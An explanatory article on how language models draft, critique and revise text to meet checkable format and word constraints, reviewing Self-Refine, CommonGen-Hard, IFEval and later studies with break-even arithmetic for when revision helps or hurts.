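# Language-model self-refinement for checkable format and lexical constraints

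## Checkable rules and the draft, check, revise loop

Self-refinement is a way to improve the output of a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer requests in words. The model writes a draft, comments on it, and then uses those comments to revise it. This takes more requests to the model but no retraining.

Many requests include checkable constraints, which are rules that a short program can test, such as staying under 100 words, returning valid JSON (a standard data format), mentioning five given products or using no commas. A checkable constraint on which words appear, how often or where is also a lexical constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for a funny tone. This is neither kind of constraint, because readers can disagree about whether a text is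 funny.

Researchers disagree about whether self-refinement works well even on rules this plain. Some experiments found large gains, while others found none once the first request stated every rule, or once no program did the checking. A good part of the disagreement comes from differences in what checks the draft and how good the draft already was. Simple arithmetic makes both points precise.

### Kinds of rule

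| Kind of rule | Example | What the program tests |
|---|---|---|
| Required words | Use "soft", "beach" and "math" in one sentence | Whether each word occurs |
| Forbidden words | Avoid "the", "and" and "of" | Whether any of them occurs |
| Length | Write 450 to 500 words, or a sentence of exactly 82 characters | A count against a range or a figure |
| Letter case | Use no capital letters | Whether any capital occurs |
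| Structure | Put the whole answer in JSON, or give exactly five bullet points | Whether the text parses, or how many bullets it has |
| Exact endings | Close with a given phrase and add nothing after it | Whether the last words match |

Even these rules have edge cases. Someone has to decide whether "well-known" is one word or two, and where a sentence ends. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with a set postscript. If the model puts the postscript in bold, the markup characters around it make a plain text match fail, and the program reports a violation where most people would see none.

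Text that passes the test can also be badly written. A sentence can contain every required word and still be nonsense, and a recipe that never repeats a word is probably a bad recipe.

### The test sets

In the CommonGen task (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a model is given three to five everyday concepts and must write one sentence that uses them all. Given "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", a good answer is "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it." Inflected forms count, so "throws" satisfies "throw". The usual score is coverage, the share of required words that appear in the output, which doesn't measure whether the sentence is plausible. One early system, ConstLeven, reached 94.5% coverage, close to the 95.3% of a stronger model, T5. But when graduate students ranked the sentences of six models for plausibility, they ranked ConstLeven first 3.2% of the time and T5 first 26.8%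 of the time.

Using three to five required words soon became too easy, so Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) raised the number to between 20 and 30 in *Self-Refine* and called the result CommonGen-Hard. A model has far more chances to omit a word from the longer list on its first attempt, which makes the task well suited to testing whether a second attempt helps.

IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues at Google, covers a wider range of rules. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more rules drawn from 25 types, and code scores all the responses. The team added one to three randomly chosen rules to a base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Strict scoring tests the response unchanged. Loose scoring also tests versions without bold and italic markup, without the first line or without the last, and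 accepts the response if any version passes. This allows the bold postscript to pass, but it can also let an overlong answer through, since deleting a line may bring it under its limit.

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes a more systematic approach, building constraints from a small grammar with two basic kinds of rule. A count rule constrains how many units of some kind a text contains, such as "happy" at most three times. A position rule sets what appears at a given place, such as "happy" as the third word or "math" as the last. The grammar combines these rules with "and" and "or", at the level of letters, words, sentences or paragraphs. The released dataset has 2,080 instances of 13 constraint structures. Yao and colleagues took the target values from real text in Wikipedia, news articles and Project Gutenberg books, so each instance has at least one natural solution. Without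 this step, a benchmark could easily include impossible requests, such as a grammatical two-word sentence beginning with "The".

COLLIE also showed that similar-looking rules can differ greatly in difficulty. In July 2023, GPT-4 always succeeded when each sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the word had to come at the end. Exact counts were harder to meet than ranges, and ranges were harder than a minimum or maximum.

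Models have improved a lot since then. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval, but its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms when it had to pass all ten close variants of a prompt. Familiarity with the test explains some of the high scores. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested models on 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

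### One rule or all of them

Responses to requests with several constraints can be scored in two ways. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints satisfied, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of requests in which every constraint is satisfied. If each request has six constraints, a model that meets each one 90% of the time, independently, has a constraint-level accuracy of 90% but an instruction-level accuracy of about 53% (0.9⁶).

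The result depends on the assumption of independence. If all the failures fell in the same few responses, instruction-level accuracy would be 90%. If no two failures fell in the same response, it would be 40%. Long word lists are even harder to satisfy in full. If each of 25 required words is present 95% of the time, independently of the others, coverage is 95%, but only about 28% of sentences contain the full list.

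The gap is smaller on IFEval, where prompts carry few rules. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 in 2023 satisfied 83.6% of single constraints and every constraint in 76.9% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues call the first figure "instruction-level" and the second "prompt-level". *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses "constraint accuracy" and "instruction accuracy" instead, as we do here, so "instruction" means a single constraint in one paper and a whole prompt in the other. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, call the stricter measure "joint success" and write it as a product of checks that each return 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the whole product 0.

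Users usually care about the stricter measure, because a product description with the right length but the wrong ending still has to be revised.

### The loop and its critic

Madaan and colleagues' procedure uses three prompts. The first produces a draft. The second includes the request and the draft, and produces feedback that should name the faulty phrase and propose a concrete change. The third produces a new draft, and includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model has its past mistakes in context. The cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that nothing more needs fixing.

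Suppose the earlier frisbee request also had a 12-word limit. The first draft reads "A man throws a frisbee in the park." The feedback should be that "dog" and "catch" are missing. The second draft, in which the man's dog catches the frisbee, has all four required words and stays within the limit, so the loop ends.

The critic, which judges the draft, can be the model that wrote it, another model, or a program. A program that tests the draft against the rule and reports the result is an external checker. If the loop gets no information from outside the model, the procedure is intrinsic self-correction, a term that Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that some earlier experiments that looked intrinsic had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one.

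Feedback based on the correct answer is unrealistic for a mathematics problem, since anyone who has the answer doesn't need the model. But a program can check a word limit using only the text and the limit, both of which are available in real use. An external checker is therefore a legitimate part of a working system for checkable constraints, although gains that depend on it are not evidence that a model can check itself.

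### When a round of revision pays

A round of revision can repair a bad draft or spoil a good one. Five quantities decide which effect wins:

- *a* is first-draft accuracy, the share of drafts that satisfy every rule.
- *r* is recall, the share of real violations that the critic reports. For simplicity, let each bad draft have one violation.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of good drafts in which the critic reports a violation that is not there.
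- *s* is the chance that revision repairs a reported violation and leaves the draft fully compliant.
- *h* is the chance that a needless revision breaks a good draft.

A good draft goes bad only if the critic raises a false alarm and the revision then does damage, which happens with probability *fh*. A bad draft becomes good only if the critic reports the violation and the revision repairs it, with probability *rs*. Accuracy after one round is therefore

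*a*(1 − *fh*) + (1 − *a*)*rs*

The gain is (1 − *a*)*rs* and the loss is *afh*. The gain is larger only while

*a* < *rs* / (*rs* + *fh*)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. Above it, revision lowers the score.

As an illustration with invented figures, let *r* = 0.6, *f* = 0.05, *s* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.5. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drafts start out good. The critic wrongly flags 40 good drafts, and revision ruins 20 of them. It also catches 120 of the 200 bad drafts, and revision repairs 84 of those. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86.4%. If 950 drafts start out good instead, revision ruins about 24 and repairs 21, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.7%. Revision breaks even at an initial accuracy of 0.42 / 0.445, or about 94.4%.

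The second case has more good drafts to spoil and fewer bad ones to fix, though the critic and the reviser are no worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect: a low rate of spoiling good drafts can cancel out a much higher rate of fixing bad ones. At the illustrative rates, a model that already scores 95.9% on IFEval would score slightly higher without revision.

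False alarms also become more likely when a request has many rules. If the critic tests six rules and each test has an independent 5% false-alarm rate, it will wrongly flag about 26% of good drafts at least once. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point drops to about 76%, and the model that started at 80% ends at 77.8%. A loop that rewrites every draft does even worse, falling from 80% to 54%, because *r* and *f* are both effectively 1.

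Measured rates do vary this much between tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted how often revision without outside feedback turned wrong answers right and right answers wrong. On SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and Mistral Large improved from 34.6% to 65.0%. Converted into the terms above, its results mean that it broke about 6% of its correct answers and repaired about half of its wrong ones, so break-even was near 89%, far above its starting accuracy. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke about 38% of its correct answers and repaired about 20% of its wrong ones. That puts break-even at roughly 34%, close to the model's starting accuracy of 35.0%, and it ended at 34.5%.

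SAT is a single task and doesn't involve writing, so it gives only indirect support for optimism about word limits. These counts also yield only the products *rs* and *fh*, not their separate factors. A low repair rate might mean that the model missed the violation, or that it detected it but could not fix it. Jiang and colleagues separate the two by having a program correctly report every remaining violation, so only revision can fail.

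The same arithmetic applies over several rounds. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work with the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − *fh* in the notation above) and the chance of correcting a wrong one (*rs*), a split their group had proposed in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). If both stay constant across rounds, accuracy converges on the break-even point, *rs* / (*rs* + *fh*). The model that began at 80% goes to 86.4%, then 90.0%, then 91.9%, and approaches 94.4%. The one that began at 95% falls towards the same value.

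Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on eight models and eight datasets, including IFEval, and the measured curves followed it closely. When they varied the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy stayed about the same. Constant rates are still a strong assumption for rule-following, because the model probably fixes the easy violations first, and any that remain after three rounds are likely to be ones it cannot detect or cannot fix.

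An accurate external checker reports every violation and raises no false alarms, so *r* = 1 and *f* = 0, and break-even rises to 100%. With *s* still at 0.7, one round raises 80% to 94% and 95% to 98.5%, without putting any good draft at risk. The remaining limit is how well the model acts on a correct report. The checker also has to test the rule that the user meant. If it rejects the bold postscript, it is raising false alarms and will send good drafts back for repair.

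## The view that models can fix rule violations by re-reading

A person who has to fit 25 given words into a short text will usually write a draft, check it against the list and add the missing words. The optimistic view of self-refinement is that a language model can do the same. Using every word on the first attempt is hard, but finding the words missing from a draft and adding a clause to include them is much easier. If so, the model already has the ability it needs, but a single pass doesn't elicit it.

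Madaan and colleagues gave this view its standard form with Self-Refine, which they tested on seven tasks, including making code faster, inventing acronyms and rewriting a favourable review as a hostile one. Success on several of these tasks is a matter of opinion. For the rewritten reviews, for example, team members who didn't know which method had produced each output preferred the refined version 75% of the time and the single-pass version 21% of the time. CommonGen-Hard, the task with 20 to 30 required words, is better evidence here because checking whether a word is present takes no judgment.

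### How the loop runs

Let *x* be the request, *M* the model, *y*ₜ the draft after *t* revisions, *fb*ₜ the feedback on that draft and ‖ the joining of texts end to end. The three steps of the loop are then:

*y*₀ = *M*(*p*_gen ‖ *x*)

*fb*ₜ = *M*(*p*_fb ‖ *x* ‖ *y*ₜ)

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*p*_refine ‖ *x* ‖ *y*₀ ‖ *fb*₀ ‖ … ‖ *y*ₜ ‖ *fb*ₜ)

The same model does all three jobs, and only the prompts *p* differ. The prompts consist largely of worked examples. In the code Madaan and colleagues released, each task has its own three prompts, named "init", "feedback" and "iterate".

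The worked examples in the feedback prompt are meant to make the comments "actionable" and "specific", which the team defines as proposing a concrete change and naming the words at fault. Models often failed to write such comments on open-ended tasks. In a sample of comments on dialogue replies, 25% were incorrect and 30% were too generic, such as a remark that the reply lacked details. It's much harder to be vague about a missing word, because a comment like "The sentence does not mention a cupcake" identifies both the fault and the remedy.

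In their conference slides, Madaan and colleagues compare self-refinement to "surface level gradient-descent". Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, gradually reduces the model's error through many small adjustments to its internal numbers. Self-refinement adjusts the text instead and leaves the model unchanged. By this analogy, the first rounds should help most.

With a list of required words, the loop can stop once no words are missing, but open-ended goals have no such natural stopping point. When GPT-4 revised a restaurant review to make it "very negative", its feedback described the review as already very negative but still included a request to make it even more negative. With acronyms, later drafts can also be worse than earlier ones. In one published run, the model scored its three successive acronyms at 21, 10 and 21 out of 25. For this task, the loop therefore returns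 the highest-scoring draft, which may not be the last one.

In the same restaurant example, GPT-4's final comment was that the review contained positive words such as "amazing" and "loved it". Those words were in the original review, but the draft GPT-4 was checking called the food revolting and contained neither of them. This is a false alarm about which words a text contains, which the optimistic view treats as easy to check. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that re-reading can fail because the model confuses the current draft with other text in its prompt.

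The procedure also needs a fairly capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, could follow the first prompt but struggled with the other two. It sometimes gave empty feedback, and it sometimes wrote an unrelated chatbot reply instead of a revision. So the claim was always that capable models could fix their own violations.

### What the first prompt asked for

The details of the CommonGen-Hard prompts are important to the dispute. The first prompt contained ten solved examples, each with a line labelled "Concepts" and a line labelled "Sentence". One example gave the words "footage", "motion", "ruin", "tilt" and "window", followed by a sentence about time-lapse footage of the sun shining through the window of a ruin. The prompt ended with the new list of words and a blank "Sentence" line for the model to complete.

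The prompt did not explicitly require the sentence to include every word, though a careful reader could infer this from the examples. The footage sentence uses all five of its given words, and so does another example about beach huts. But these examples are also short, and a model that imitates them will write one short sentence, which is too short to include 30 words.

Huang and colleagues reproduce a draft that a model wrote from a list of 30 words. Its sentence is about a toddler in snow boots who takes some plaster off a wall and ends up wrapping their head around a headphone. Counting inflected forms, it includes 16 of the listed words (53%). It omits the other 14, which are "silhouette", "dunk", "item", "press", "mother", "pit", "cupcake", "priest", "rink", "counter", "rest", "piano", "wine" and "serve".

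In the feedback step, the model is asked which concepts from the list are missing from the sentence. No program supplies the missing words, so this is intrinsic self-correction as defined earlier. For the toddler sentence, correct feedback would list the 14 words above. In the revision step, the model is asked for a sentence that takes the feedback into account.

A much smaller example from the team's appendix shows a full round of feedback and revision. The required words are "beach", "vacation" and "relaxation", and the draft begins "During our beach vacation". The feedback is to include the keywords and keep the sentence coherent. In the revision, the beach vacation "was filled with relaxation", which adds the missing word and keeps the other two.

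Coverage comes in only as the final score, and it measures only the first half of that feedback, the keywords.

### Coverage before and after

The team ran the task on 200 word lists with three OpenAI models that were current in early 2023.

| Model | Coverage of first draft | Coverage after the loop | Gain in points | Share of missing words recovered (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 37% | 9 | 13% |
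| ChatGPT | 44% | 67% | 23 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 45% | 30 | 35% |

These gains are very large for a method that involves no training. GPT-4's score tripled, and given a list of 25 words, ChatGPT would use an average of 11 in its first draft and nearly 17 in its final draft.

However, GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, had the lowest first-draft coverage, equivalent to fewer than four words out of 25. After the whole loop it had only caught up with ChatGPT's first draft. GPT-4 could probably fit more than four given words into a sentence. More likely, it followed the short examples closely and didn't treat the list as a set of requirements. If so, part of its gain came from the feedback prompt, which first made clear that a missing word was a fault. The main objection to the result is based on this. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first request, a single draft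 scored higher than the refined ones.

The scores also rose by less in each round. Averaged over the three models, coverage was 29.0% for the first draft, then 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7% after one, two and three revisions. Each gain was roughly half the one before, and if that pattern had continued, coverage would have levelled off at about 53%. This fits the gradient-descent analogy but not the simple picture of a writer ticking off a list. If the model could reliably identify the missing words and add them at will, one or two rounds should have brought coverage close to 100%.

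Coverage alone can't show whether the model fell short because of poor recall, failed repairs or the loss of old words as it added new ones.

Most of ChatGPT's final drafts probably still broke the rule by omitting at least one of the 25 required words. At 67% coverage, only about one sentence in 20,000 would contain the full list if omissions were independent, though that figure is only a rough guide. The experiment shows that a model can bring a draft closer to compliance by re-reading it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can reach full compliance.

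These performance levels are now out of date, but the reasons the loop helped in 2023 could still hold, and they are the more interesting part of the view.

### Why required words suit the loop

Madaan and colleagues offered two explanations for the large gains. The first, noted earlier, is that a long list leaves a lot to fix in a second attempt. The second is that the task has an enormous number of acceptable outputs, so the model can explore them from one draft to the next and doesn't have to find a single correct sentence.

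In terms of the previous section's arithmetic, the first explanation is about a low starting accuracy, *a*, which left room for a gain but would do so equally in any hard task, including ones where the loop fails. The second is about the chance of a successful repair, *s*. If "cupcake" is missing from the toddler sentence, the toddler can be holding one, or there can be one on the counter, which adds two missing words at once. Almost any addition will work, whereas a wrong answer to a sum has to change to one particular number.

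Another advantage of required words, which the team did not mention, is that false alarms do fairly little harm. If the feedback wrongly reports that "piano" is missing, the model adds a second "piano" and the sentence still satisfies the rule. The probability *h* that a needless revision breaks a good draft should therefore be low, as long as the model adds to the sentence without rewriting it from scratch. The same mistake is more harmful under a length limit, because the extra word may take the text over the limit. Results for required words therefore may not carry over to every other checkable constraint, or to requests that combine several.

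### The same loop on mathematics

The seven tasks included GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level math problems that the models answered by writing short Python programs. The loop barely changed the models' results on these problems.

| Model | First answer | After the loop | After the loop, revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% | 64.1% | 68.9% |
| ChatGPT | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
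| GPT-4 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% |

A gain of 0.2 points is about three problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. In their slides, Madaan and colleagues explain the small gain by saying, "It's hard to spot mistakes!" A wrong solution can look orderly throughout and still contain one bad operation. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

About 25% of ChatGPT's first answers were wrong, and it criticized at most 6% of all its answers. Even if every criticism was aimed at a wrong answer, it caught no more than 24% of its errors. Because it revised so few answers, it also had little chance to spoil correct ones, which is probably why the scores stayed flat rather than falling.

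The last column of the table shows the scores when the team used the known answers to decide which solutions to revise. The team presented this as a way to find the bottleneck and acknowledged that it was unrealistic. The scores improved, so failing to notice errors was clearly part of the problem. It can't have been the whole problem, because even with perfect information about which answers were wrong, the models corrected only about 6% to 13% of them. Being told that an answer is wrong is less useful than being told where it is wrong. A missing-word report locates the fault, leaving nothing further to diagnose.

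In experiments by proponents of self-refinement, the same loop and models gained up to 30 points on including required words but nothing on mathematics. The proponents never claimed that the method works on everything. They suggested that some errors are easier to spot than others, which is plausible but too imprecise to predict how well the method will work on a new task.

### Answers that come apart into easy checks

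Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes*, surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable case of a model correcting itself on general tasks with feedback from prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. The clearest examples were tasks whose answers break into parts the model can check one at a time.

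Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) turns a model's draft answer into a series of smaller questions. The CoVe paper gives the example of a request to name some politicians who were born in New York. If the draft has eight names, the model can check each person's birthplace separately and remove a wrong name without changing the rest. Producing the list in one go is harder because every name has to be right at once.

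A list of required words has the same structure. The 30 words in the toddler example become 30 yes-or-no questions, each of which requires only a search through one sentence. The answer for "cupcake" doesn't depend on the answer for "priest". In a chain of calculations, however, each step uses earlier results, so a step can be done correctly and still give the wrong answer because of an earlier error.

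Kamoi and colleagues class the required-words task as a "verifiable task" rather than one with decomposable answers. They describe it as using five given words, although the CommonGen-Hard lists were four to six times as long. Another of their verifiable tasks is the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four whole numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A solution can take many attempts to find but only one calculation to check. They expect self-correction to work well on such tasks because being able to check answers this easily is the same as having a strong external tool or the correct answer.

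This is the strongest general argument for the optimistic view, and it explains both of the results above. But it assumes, without demonstrating it, that a language model can check its own draft against a word list as well as a program can, which is almost perfectly. GPT-4's phantom "amazing" is a small reason to doubt this, and the levelling-off at around half of the required words is a larger one. The survey also adds no new measurement on this point. Its example of success with word lists is the Self-Refine experiment, so the two sources together provide one result and a reason to expect it.

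The survey is critical of Self-Refine elsewhere. It argues that a fair test has to start from the best draft the model can produce with the information available to the later steps, and it objects to the first prompts for mathematics, coding and dialogue. The first dialogue prompt, for instance, listed "not interesting" as a desired trait of a reply, and the feedback prompt then penalized dull replies. The survey's list of unfair comparisons leaves out the required-words task, but that task raises the same concern because its first prompt doesn't tell the model to use every word. The survey also recommends measuring the accuracy of the feedback directly, which would have helped to explain why coverage stalled.

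If the decomposability condition is right, re-reading should work better for some checkable constraints than for others. Forbidden words and rules about how each sentence begins are as easy to check separately as required words. With a limit of exactly 82 characters, the word lengths can be added up, but no part of the draft is right or wrong by itself, and one counting error makes the total wrong. A program can count characters as easily as it can search for a word. A model that checks by reading would need to keep an accurate running count, which is closer to the arithmetic on which the loop failed.

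## The view that a complete first request does the same work

If a model can add a missing word once feedback points it out, it could presumably have used that word in its first draft. Huang and colleagues argue that the model left words out on CommonGen-Hard because the first prompt never clearly asked for every word. On this view, the feedback supplied the missing instruction, and a first request that included it would get the same result in one call.

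They also expect this on general grounds, because a well-trained model's first response to a well-written prompt should already be about the best it can produce. Feedback then acts as an additional prompt, which helps if it adds something new about the task but otherwise may pull the model away from a good response. On the optimistic view, the first response need not be the model's best, because fixing a draft is easier for a model than writing a compliant one.

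### The replication

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a mid-2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. They first used the original prompts, then replaced the initial prompt with the word list and the instruction "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". They kept the original feedback and revision prompts. The full loop took seven model calls, one for the draft and two for each of three rounds.

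| First prompt | Coverage of first draft (1 call) | Coverage after the loop (7 calls) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 61.1% | +8.1 |
| Demands all the words | 81.8% | 75.1% | −6.7 |

The new first prompt raised coverage by 28.8 points, more than three times the gain from the loop. For a list of 25 words, the original prompt produced a draft with about 13 of them, and the loop raised this to 15. The new prompt produced a first draft with about 20, and the loop then reduced this to 19.

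The better prompt also took little skill to write, since the team describes it as "casually written". With this prompt and the 30 words that had produced the toddler sentence, the model wrote an 11-sentence paragraph about a winter park, in which a priest ice-skates and someone plasters a wall with "an item resembling a tool". Counting inflected forms, the paragraph includes all 30 words except "rest".

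### How a better draft turns a gain into a loss

The break-even formula explains how the same loop can help one draft and harm another. It applies to single words as well as to whole drafts. Let *c* be the coverage of the first draft, *g* the chance that the loop adds a missing word, and *l* the chance that it loses a word that was already there. Coverage after the loop is then

*c*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *c*)*g*

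Here *g* replaces *rs* and *l* replaces *fh*, but a single word can be lost even when the feedback is correct. For example, the model may drop "priest" while rewriting a sentence to include "cupcake". A whole draft that is already good is at risk only when the feedback reports a fault that isn't there.

If *l* and *g* were the same under both first prompts, the two results would fix their values:

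0.611 = 0.530(1 − *l*) + 0.470*g*

0.751 = 0.818(1 − *l*) + 0.182*g*

The solution is *l* ≈ 0.16 and *g* ≈ 0.35, so the loop breaks even at about 69% coverage. The original first drafts were below that level, and the new ones were above it. With 25 required words, the loop would add about four words to an original draft and lose two. A new draft has few words missing, so the loop would add fewer than two and lose more than three.

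This account fits the results but doesn't test the formula, because two unknowns can usually be made to fit two results. The rates also vary between versions of the model. At these values, Madaan and colleagues' ChatGPT run would have risen from 44% coverage to about 57%, but it reached 67%.

The loss may reflect mismatched prompts more than any weakness in re-reading. The original revision prompt asks for a sentence, but the new first drafts were paragraphs, so the model may have lost words by condensing the paragraphs to fit. A revision prompt that asked for a paragraph would have separated the two explanations.

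### What counts as a fair test

Huang and colleagues draw a two-part rule from such cases. The first part is that the first request and the feedback prompt should be written with equal effort. Any requirement in the feedback prompt should also appear in the first request, as in the fair test that Kamoi and colleagues describe.

The second part is equal computation. A loop of seven calls should be compared with other ways of using seven calls. In mathematics, the usual alternative is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared each method with repeated sampling at the same total number of generated tokens (words or pieces of words). Self-Refine scored lower than repeated sampling even with the largest model in the study, which had 7 billion parameters. Because the study tested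 small models on mathematics, it supports comparing methods at equal computation more than it supports any conclusion about word lists.

Different drafts of a paragraph rarely match, so a majority vote makes no sense for writing. The natural equivalent is to have the model write seven drafts and a program keep the one with the highest coverage. Huang and colleagues didn't run this comparison on CommonGen-Hard, but their conclusion about the original loop didn't depend on it, since one call with the new prompt had already beaten seven calls with the old prompts.

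Even a complete first request may not be a fully fair baseline, because a feedback prompt also repeats the rules just before the model writes again. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment on dialogues of up to 20 turns in which requirements accumulated. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised the share that models satisfied by an average of 22.3 points. Some of the apparent benefit of re-reading a draft could therefore come from re-reading the request.

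### What the replication leaves open

The replication covers one version of one model on one task, and the new prompt changed more than the emphasis on "ALL". It specified a paragraph, whereas the original prompt led to a single sentence, and a paragraph has far more room for the 30 required words. The new prompt, as printed, also lacked the ten solved examples that had encouraged short answers. The result is strong evidence that the original first prompt was inadequate, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. A defender of the loop could also reply that fitting 30 words into one sentence is a different and harder task.

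Coverage can't show whether the loop made the paragraphs read better while losing words. It also doesn't show how few responses included every word. If omissions were independent, coverage of 81.8% would mean that fewer than 1% of drafts contained all 25 words. The complete request produced higher coverage than the loop, but some required words were still missing.

Results from other models give this view some support. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) reports that most models included more of the given concepts when the first prompt also told them to use the concepts in a particular order. The extra instruction apparently made the purpose of the list clearer.

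For required words, newer models may have made the dispute largely obsolete. In *THOUGHTSCULPT* (2024), GPT-4 with Self-Refine reached 98.5% coverage on CommonGen-Hard, compared with 45% in the original experiment. In 2025, the best of 20 models on the IFScale test included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report. Arize's rerun of the test, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), found that current models could include all 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% for lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems and ran few trials per setting, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. There is now almost nothing to fix when a leading model is given a list of 20 to 30 words.

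### When the request has many kinds of rule

The main reply to Huang and colleagues is that stating a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, especially when the request has many other rules. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten instructions at once. As the number grew, the models followed a smaller share of the instructions and less often followed all of them in one response. In Python coding tasks with more style rules, the code passed its functional tests at about the same rate, but far fewer programs also followed every style rule.

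Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured the decline in more detail. The test has 36 kinds of checkable constraint, from a forbidden word to a set number of sentences. Each request states between one and twelve of them, and a program screens out combinations that it can identify as impossible. Averaged over 15 models, constraint-level accuracy for a request with *k* constraints was close to

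72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint therefore cut the average by about 8% of its value. With eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of them on average, but all eight in only 5.7% of responses. If models had met each constraint independently 41% of the time, fewer than 0.1% of responses would have met all eight. The actual figure is higher partly because the models differ a lot and partly because some failures share a cause. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

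GPT-5.5 did best. Given seven constraints, it satisfied about 84% of them, but it satisfied all seven in fewer than half of its responses. For 12 of the 15 models, full compliance fell below half at three constraints or fewer. These thresholds somewhat understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, since many of the rules are strange and some responses ran out of space before the final answer. Still, the same model that has trouble with seven mixed rules could include thousands of required words in Arize's test, so the number of rules is a poor guide to difficulty. Required words are usually compatible with one another and need no running count. In Vasileva's test, accuracy on structural rules fell twice as much per added constraint, relative to its initial level, as accuracy on lexical rules.

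A request whose instructions contradict each other can't be fully met, however it is worded. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to 20 instructions at random without removing contradictions. Compliance with individual instructions fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20% for GPT-5-mini. Part of this decline was unavoidable, because a response can't have both at most 50 words and at least 150, and a response that is entirely JSON can't contain the headings other instructions required.

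They also tested a better first request. One call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the instructions as an organised checklist and noted which of two conflicting rules had priority. For requests with 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reliable change for Sonnet itself. So a good first request needs more than a mention of every rule, at least for weaker models. The rewritten request also ended with an instruction to verify every constraint before finalising the answer, so it was partly a request for self-checking.

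### Revision after a complete request

Vasileva directly tested what re-reading adds when the first request already states every rule. A second call gave the model its own response to check and revise, without feedback from a program. The share of fully compliant responses rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. The gains are evidence against the strict claim that revision can't improve on a complete request, but the comparison was rough because some second calls failed. DeepSeek had also run short of output space on the first attempt, so part of its gain may have come from having more room.

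The zero for Claude is hard to interpret because a recent model's "first draft" may already be the product of a loop like Self-Refine, which would leave less for a separate round of revision to add. In another of Vasileva's examples, Claude had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Before giving its final answer, it drafted sentences, counted their words and revised one that had 11 words instead of 10. In the final answer, two of the three pairs that had to match were still off by one word.

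The fullest study of revision under these conditions is Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy's *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025). They rebuilt 538 IFEval prompts so that each had ten instructions, chosen to avoid direct contradictions, and then made shorter versions by removing some. Every instruction was in the first request. They call their method Instruction Boosting, and its two main variants work as follows:

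- In Detect+Repair, a language model judges which instructions the draft has broken. The writing model receives that list and rewrites the draft, changing only what is necessary.
- In Best-of-N, the writing model produces five different rewrites of the draft. The judge estimates how many instructions each one follows, and the rewrite with the highest estimate becomes the answer.

Best-of-N gave the larger gains. The figures below are constraint-level accuracy, as measured by a program.

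| | Two instructions | Ten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model's first draft (Mixtral-8x7B) | 56% | 39% |
| Strongest model's first draft (Llama-3.3-70B) | 88% | 66% |
| Largest gain from Best-of-N | 7 points (Mixtral-8x22B) | 4 points (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Llama-3.3-70B when a program picks the rewrite | 89% | 75% |

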